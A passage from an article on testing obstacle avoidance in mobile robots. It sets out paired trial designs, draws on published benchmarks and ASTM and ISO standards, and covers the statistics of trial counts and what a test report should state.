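2. **List trial:** Barriers close the middle and right aisles, so the only way through is on the left. After the far goal, the list continues with a second goal a little way behind the starting point.
3. **Single-goal trial:** The barriers are the same, but the far goal is the only one. The evaluator switches off the robot's skip rule and its own time limits, and gives it five minutes.
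4. **Enclosed trial:** Barriers close all three aisles. The robot has the same two goals as in the list trial.
5. **Side trial:** One barrier stands lengthwise against the side of the middle aisle, leaving room to drive straight past. The robot has one goal.
6. **Switched trial:** Barriers close the middle and left aisles, so the only way through is now on the right. Everything else is as in the single-goal trial.

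The table gives the expected results for A, B and two other robots. One ignores its sensors and drives straight at each goal. The other repeats a recorded route through the left aisle and back, without checking for obstacles.

| Trial | Robot A | Robot B | Drives blind | Repeats a recorded route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | Drives straight to the goal | Drives straight to the goal | Drives straight to the goal | Reaches the goal through the left aisle |
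| List | Reaches both goals through the left aisle | Stops, skips the far goal, reaches the second | Hits the barrier | Reaches both goals through the left aisle |
| Single-goal | Reaches the goal through the left aisle | Stops and stays there | Hits the barrier | Reaches the goal through the left aisle |
| Enclosed | Finds no route, skips the far goal, reaches the second | Stops, skips the far goal, reaches the second | Hits the barrier | Hits the barrier in the left aisle |
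| Side | Drives straight to the goal | Drives straight to the goal | Drives straight to the goal | Reaches the goal through the left aisle |
| Switched | Reaches the goal through the right aisle | Stops and stays there | Hits the barrier | Hits the barrier in the left aisle |

Robot A and the robot with the recorded route behave the same way in the list and single-goal trials. The clear trial separates them because the recorded-route robot still makes a detour when nothing is in its way, much like the chickens that ignored a shortcut. The switched trial separates them more sharply because the recorded-route robot hits the barrier. With a safety layer, it would stop at the barrier but still wouldn't reach the goal.

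The side trial identifies robots that stop whenever an obstacle comes into view. Such a robot would fail every trial with a closed aisle, as B does, but it would also stop beside a barrier that isn't in its way. It is too cautious, and a better route planner might not help.

*A Single RF Emitter-Based Indoor Navigation Method for Autonomous Service Robots* describes a test that used parts of this design, with a straight run without obstacles as a control, followed by a similar run with an obstacle in the way. The researchers compared a preliminary system, which could locate the target and drive towards it, with a full system that also made maps and planned paths. They expected the two to perform identically on the clear run and the full system to do better on the run with the obstacle.

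The order of the trials matters if a robot remembers obstacles. If A still has the barrier on its map when the clear trial begins, it will take the left aisle for no visible reason and look like the robot with the recorded route. ASTM's *Standard Practice for Recording the A-UGV Test Configuration* (2023) warns that, in repeated runs of an avoidance test, vehicles that update their maps may behave differently from vehicles with a fixed map. The evaluator should reset the map before each trial and mix up the order of the trials.

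People who hold any of the three views could accept this protocol. Those who rely on outcome scores need only count arrivals and contacts. Those who infer capability get trials that differ in known ways, which they could also use in a measurement layout. Those who examine mechanisms can see what happens when the robot's software is changed in the single-goal trial, though they would still want to read the robot's settings and logs.

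### Telling a missing ability from a dropped goal

The single-goal trial separates avoidance from skipping because B has no other goal to drive to. In the list trial, B can finish its run without a collision by driving to the second goal. With one goal and no skip rule, the robot can only reach the goal, touch something, or run out of time after five minutes. To reach the goal without contact, it has to drive away from the barrier and come through the left aisle, which is obstacle avoidance in the strict sense. RVN-Bench also rules out skipping, by ending the run at the first failure.

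Disabling skipping can require changing more than one setting. On a Nav2 robot, the evaluator has to turn on `stop_on_failure`, remove any time limit on the goal, and switch off any component that deletes goals before the robot sets out.

Comparing the list trial with the single-goal trial shows whether a robot lacks the ability to make the detour or drops the goal before using it. As before, let *c* be the probability that the robot gets around the obstacle if it tries, and *w* the probability that it drops the goal without trying. Then

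arrival rate in the list trial = (1 − *w*) × *c*

arrival rate in the single-goal trial = *c*

and so *w* = 1 − (list rate / single-goal rate).

If a robot reaches the far goal in 2 of 20 list trials and 18 of 20 single-goal trials, *c* is about 0.9 and *w* is about 0.89, so the robot can make the detour but usually skips the goal. If it reaches the goal in 2 of 20 trials of each kind, *c* is about 0.1 and *w* is about 0, so it keeps trying and usually fails.

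B never arrives in either trial, so *c* is zero and the formula for *w* divides zero by zero. Arrivals alone don't show whether B would keep a goal it could reach, but its list of missed waypoints shows that it skips.

The formula also assumes that *c* is the same in both trials. A robot with five minutes to spare may find a route on its fourth attempt that it would not have found on its first. The estimate of *w* then includes goals that the robot tried to reach but gave up on too early.

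A failure in both trials could have a cause other than the planner, such as a map that marks the left aisle as closed. The logs and a trial through the left aisle with no obstacles can help identify the cause.

Contacts in the single-goal trial need to be counted separately from those in the list trial, because B may approach the same barrier repeatedly when skipping is off. Combining the counts would make B look more dangerous than it is with its normal settings.

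### Paired trials in LIBERO-MAX

The closest published model for comparing runs with and without an obstacle is *LIBERO-MAX* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026), which tests whether policies that control simulated robot arms can finish a task when something changes partway through. None of the robots has to navigate a building, so the benchmark offers a method for navigation tests but no evidence about mobile robots.

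The benchmark has 8,000 pairs of runs. In the base run, the policy carries out its task without an added change. In the dynamic run, the simulator starts from the same state and replays the same actions until the arm first comes close to a chosen object. It then makes one change, and the policy has to continue from there. The two runs are identical up to that moment, so earlier arm movements can't explain a difference in the result. OSMA-Bench matches its scenes by swapping obstacles in the same position, but doesn't replay a robot's actions in this way.

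There are eight kinds of change, with 1,000 pairs each. One puts an obstacle where the arm approaches its target. Others move the target, an object's destination, or the camera. The researchers chose the cases without looking at how any policy performed on them, so they could not favour cases that suit a particular policy.

Success rates fell for all 14 policies after a change, by between 11.0 and 25.7 percentage points overall. Inserting an obstacle lowered them much less, by between 1.8 points for MolmoAct2 and 8.3 points for GR00T N1.7. Together, the two changes that moved the target or destination reduced success by between 21.2 and 52.4 points.

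The arms may not be good at avoidance, even though obstacles lowered their scores only slightly. The score records whether the arm completed its task, so an arm that pushed the obstacle aside could presumably still succeed. Some obstacles may also have left the arm's usual path open.

Other failures may not have been the policy's fault, because the changes may have made some tasks impossible. The researchers designed the changes to leave a way of completing each task, and automatic checks confirmed that the scenes were physically valid. But these checks don't prove that every task was still possible, and the researchers had not completed a human check of this. The equivalent mistake in a navigation test would be to count an enclosed goal as a detour goal, which is easy to avoid with a map of the three aisles.

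Zhang and colleagues also report how often the change happened and how often the policy then received a new observation. These two rates ranged from 87.7% to 96.6% across policies, or roughly 7,000 to 7,700 of the 8,000 cases. In the remaining cases, the arm never came close enough to trigger the change, or the policy never received an observation afterwards. These cases still count towards the success rate.

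A navigation test also needs to report the share of runs that came near the barrier, because a robot that deletes a goal in advance never does. Suppose the barrier lowers the arrival rate by 45 percentage points across all runs, but only half of the runs came close enough for it to matter. If the other half ended the same way with and without the barrier, the arrival rate fell by 90 points among the runs that met it.

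Keeping the results in pairs also reveals changes that averages hide. In a separate test with 1,000 camera shifts, the policy HiMem-WAM succeeded in 72.5% of base runs and 72.6% of runs with a shift. With the camera shifted, however, it failed 66 cases that it had completed in the base run and completed 67 that it had failed.

Timing also mattered in the same test. Another policy, X-VLA, succeeded in 1.3% of runs when the camera had moved before the start and in 12.4% when it moved partway through. Navigation tests should therefore record whether the barrier was in place before the robot set off. A robot that meets a new barrier halfway down the aisle has to turn back, while one that sees it from the start can go straight to the left aisle.

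In simulation, an evaluator could exactly replay a mobile robot's movements up to the barrier. On a real floor, the best approximation is to alternate clear and single-goal trials from the same marked starting point. The evaluator can then count only the pairs with different results, as the exact McNemar test used for LIBERO-MAX does. If the barrier made no difference, the failure in each of these pairs would be equally likely to occur in either trial. Suppose B arrives in the clear trial and fails the single-goal trial in all six pairs. If the barrier made no difference, the chance of six differences in the same direction would be 2 × (1/2)⁶, or about 3%.

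### How many trials are enough

Suppose a robot gets through 20 list trials without a contact. The upper bound on *k*, the probability of a contact each time, with 95% confidence is the value at which such a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

*k* = 1 − 0.05^(1/20) = 0.14.

The collision rate is therefore probably below 14%. But suppose the robot skipped the far goal in 16 of those trials and tried to get past the barrier in only four. Only those four were encounters, and the bound becomes

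*k* = 1 − 0.05^(1/4) = 0.53.

Both bounds are correct, but the 14% applies to contacts per trial and the 53% to contacts per attempt to get past an obstacle.

ASTM's *Standard Test Method for Navigation* (2021) includes a table of how many repetitions are needed to show a given success rate if there are no failures. With 95% confidence, it takes 29 repetitions to show a success rate of at least 90%, 59 for 95% and 299 for 99%. If a robot attempts only one detour in five, an evaluator needs about 145 list trials to collect 29 encounters. In single-goal trials, a robot that keeps trying has an encounter every time, so 29 trials are enough.

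Far fewer trials are needed to tell a robot that makes detours from one that doesn't. Suppose the first reaches the goal in 90% of single-goal trials and the second in 5%, allowing for accidents such as someone moving the barrier. If a robot succeeds in four trials out of five, the ratio of the probabilities is

(0.9⁴ × 0.1) / (0.05⁴ × 0.95) ≈ 11,000.

The result is about 11,000 times as likely from the robot that makes detours. The table gives the same comparison for every possible result.

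| Successes in five trials | Probability if the robot makes detours | Probability if it doesn't | Result favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00001 | 0.77 | No detours, by about 77,000 to 1 |
| 1 | 0.00045 | 0.20 | No detours, by about 450 to 1 |
| 2 | 0.0081 | 0.021 | No detours, by about 2.6 to 1 |
| 3 | 0.073 | 0.0011 | Detours, by about 65 to 1 |
| 4 | 0.33 | 0.00003 | Detours, by about 11,000 to 1 |
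| 5 | 0.59 | 0.0000003 | Detours, by about 1.9 million to 1 |

Only a result of two successes would leave much doubt, and either robot would rarely produce it.

Five trials are enough for this comparison only because the two assumed success rates are far apart. Four successes in five are only about twice as likely from a robot that succeeds 90% of the time as from one that succeeds 50% of the time. The usual 95% confidence interval for four out of five runs from 28% to 99%. An evaluator who wants to know how good a robot is at detours, and not just whether it makes them, needs many more trials.

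The odds also cover only two explanations. The robot with the recorded route would succeed in all five single-goal trials, and the odds would then overwhelmingly favor detours, so the evaluator also needs the switched trial.

Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026) report in *Beyond Binary Success* that trials on real robots are slow and that evaluations of robot arms often have only 10 to 60 trials. With an ordinary statistical test, checking the results after each trial and stopping as soon as they look convincing raises the risk of a false finding. Snyder and colleagues developed N-SCORE, a method that allows early stopping while keeping that risk within a chosen limit.

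N-SCORE compares two robots pair by pair. It starts with an evidence score *X* of 1 and, after each pair of trials, multiplies it by

1 + ξ × (*r*₁ − *r*₀).

Here *r*₁ and *r*₀ are the two robots' results, each between 0 and 1, and ξ is a number between 0 and 1 calculated from the earlier results. The evaluator stops and declares the first robot better when *X* reaches 1/α, where α is the accepted risk of a wrong declaration. For a risk of 5%, the threshold is 20. If A arrived and B failed in every pair and ξ were fixed at 0.5, *X* would grow by 50% with each pair and pass 20 after eight pairs. In tests on existing results, N-SCORE needed up to 70% fewer trials than standard methods that fix the number of trials in advance.

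Tests can give partial credit instead of recording only success or failure. Snyder and colleagues point out that a robot that completes 90% of a task and one that never moves can both have a success rate of zero. Their method can use partial credit, and in their tests this often distinguished between robots sooner.

Partial credit could mislead an evaluator here. When B stops half a metre in front of a barrier in the middle of the aisle, it has covered 4.5 of the ten metres in a straight line and would get 45% credit. But it must drive back 4.5 metres before starting the 16-metre detour, so it is now 20.5 metres from the goal by the shortest available route, up from 16 at the start. Evaluators who give credit for progress should measure it along that route.

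### What official tests require

*Preliminary Development of a Test Method for Obstacle Detection and Avoidance* (2016) proposed a test for industrial vehicles when there was no standard method for comparing their abilities. ASTM approved the first version of its navigation test in 2017. NIST, the US standards institute, lists a 2019 guide by Roger Bostelman and Elena Messina that recommends levels of autonomy for these vehicles.

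In ASTM's navigation test, a vehicle drives repeatedly from a start line to a goal line through an area bounded by walls, laser beams or floor markings. It may take any route within the area. Touching a boundary or an obstacle counts as a failure, unless the vehicle touches it with a contact sensor that it uses to navigate. Obstacles are optional, and the standard doesn't yet provide for moving ones.

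The person who requests ASTM's test sets the "intended behavior" that counts as success. Usually the vehicle has to reach the goal without a collision. But the requester may block the way to the goal with an obstacle and require the vehicle to stop and ask for help. B would pass that version if it asked for help instead of skipping the goal. It would fail a version that required it to reach the goal when one aisle was closed and the one beside it was open. Readers therefore learn little from a statement that a vehicle passed the test with obstacles unless it also gives the intended behaviour.

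The clear, single-goal, side and switched trials would fit this standard. It allows larger areas with several routes, and the ten-metre aisles would meet its minimum length for vehicles up to 2.5 metres long. The list trial fits less well, because each repetition runs from a start to one goal, so the vehicle has no next goal to skip to. The standard calculates speed from the length of the area's centre line, not the distance the vehicle drove, so the speed figure alone wouldn't reveal all unnecessary detours. However, the standard recommends recording the vehicle's position throughout, and that record would show them.

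ASTM's 2020 capability guide lists any available test methods under each ability. For driving around a box that partly blocks a hallway, it lists the navigation test and two other standards. It lists none for taking a different aisle when the first is blocked, the ability that separates A from B at the pallet.

One of the other two, ASTM's *Standard Test Method for Grid-Video Obstacle Measurement* (2017), measures how much a vehicle slows down when an object appears in its path and it should stop rather than take another way. B could do very well on it. But the capability guide lists this test under driving around obstacles as well as under stopping, so a reader has to check what the vehicle did.

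In the tests in ISO's standard for service robots, the robot normally drives at its rated speed with its rated load, on a hard, level floor, in light between 100 and 1,000 lux. The test paths scale with the robot's width, rounded up to the next multiple of 500 millimetres. A robot 600 millimetres wide therefore has a length unit of 1,000 millimetres. The 2024 edition added tests for path deviation, narrow passages and mapping accuracy.

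Users of the ISO standard choose which characteristics to test. A manufacturer could therefore test obstacle detection without testing obstacle avoidance, so a buyer should ask for both results. ISO also says that the standard is not for verifying safety requirements.

Safety tests often require only that a robot stop. In *Benchmarking Robots for Everyday Environments* (2026), a robot for cleaning an underpass passed a test based on the safety standard IEC 63327 by detecting objects and stopping in time. Stopping is the right requirement for preventing injuries, but B would also pass such a test if its brakes and sensors were good enough.

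ARRNet's procedure for farm robots sets limits on reaction time, clearance and stopping accuracy, and allows no collisions. None of its success criteria requires the robot to reach the far end of the path, even when the trial tests going around an obstacle. It sets minimums of five repetitions per trial and a 95% detection rate. Five repetitions without a failure are weak evidence of that rate, because they are also consistent with a failure rate of up to 45%.

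The table summarises what B would need to do in these tests, judging by their stated criteria.

| Test | Requirement that matters here | Could B pass? |
|---|---|---|
| ASTM navigation, goal reachable by a detour | Reach the goal without contact | No |
| ASTM navigation, goal unreachable | Stop, and ask for help if the requester requires it | Yes, with skipping off and a way to ask for help |
| ASTM grid-video | Slow down for an object in the path | Yes |
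| IEC 63327 object test, as used for the cleaning robot | Detect objects and stop in time | Yes |
| ARRNet, going around an obstacle | Keep clear of the obstacle, with no collision | Yes, if testers accept a stop |

### What a report should state

Evaluators who watch the same run can disagree about whether the robot succeeded. *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science* (Kress-Gazit, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2024) describes three of the researchers watching a robot pour ice into a sink, hesitate, and then tip the cup over on the table. Two considered this a failure and the third a success. The paper recommends that someone other than the evaluator write detailed success criteria in advance. When a robot is given a list of goals, the criteria have to specify whether skipping one counts as a failure.

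Kress-Gazit and colleagues also recommend a rubric, a list of yes-or-no questions about each run. Their results for robots that flip a pancake and serve it on a plate show why a single number isn't enough.

| Policy | Collided with anything | Flipped the pancake | Completed the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 of 18 | 18 of 18 | 15 of 18 |
| B | 2 of 17 | 16 of 17 | 11 of 17 |
| C | 0 of 23 | 23 of 23 | 4 of 23 |

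Policy C had no collisions but the lowest success rate, and the rubric shows that it usually failed when it had to pick the pancake up again. A rubric for the aisles could record whether the robot touched anything, left the blocked aisle, entered another one, abandoned the goal, and arrived.

Software can answer some of these questions, but its rules must be written carefully. In another task, the researchers wanted a robot arm to push a bowl without touching the table. They wrote a rule that whenever the arm made contact with something, its height had to be above a certain value, and they scored each run by how far it was from breaking the rule. Runs in which the arm made contact scored around zero. Runs in which it never touched the bowl scored about 80, so the arm counted as safest when it failed to do the task.

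A rule about keeping a safe distance while passing an obstacle would favour B in the same way, because B never passes one. A better rule for finding robots like B is that a robot may drop a goal only if no route to it exists. Robot A follows this rule at the enclosed goal, and robot B breaks it at the pallet. The evaluator still has to count arrivals, since a robot that sits at the pallet forever never drops a goal and so never breaks the rule.

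Conditions can change during testing without anyone noticing. One shirt-folding policy succeeded in 13 of 20 runs from four starting arrangements. After the laboratory was reorganised, it failed all eight runs from the same arrangements. If its true success rate had still been 65%, the chance of eight failures would have been about one in 4,400. Spreading clear trials through the day would help catch such changes in the aisle tests. Kress-Gazit and colleagues advise anyone comparing robots to alternate them within one session and not to tell the evaluator which one is running.

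A report on a navigation test should state at least the following:

- The planner, controller and safety layer, and the settings for skipping, retries and time limits.
- Whether the robot kept obstacles on its map between trials.
- A map showing which goals were clear, which needed a detour and which were enclosed, with the length of the shortest route to each reachable goal.
- The size and position of each obstacle, and when it appeared. ASTM's *Standard Practice for Describing Stationary Obstacles Utilized within A-UGV Test Methods* (2019) asks for enough detail that someone else can reproduce the obstacle.
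- The rules for arrival, contact and success, fixed before the first trial.
- The number of trials of each kind, and the rule for deciding when to stop testing.
- The result for every goal: reached, skipped, still trying when time ran out, or ended by a contact.
- The number of encounters, and the number of contacts during them.
- Every occasion on which a person helped the robot.

A short report on B might say only that B finished the list in all 20 list trials with no collisions. Including the details above would show that B skipped all 20 detour goals, had no encounters, and reached the goal in all five clear trials but in none of the five single-goal trials.
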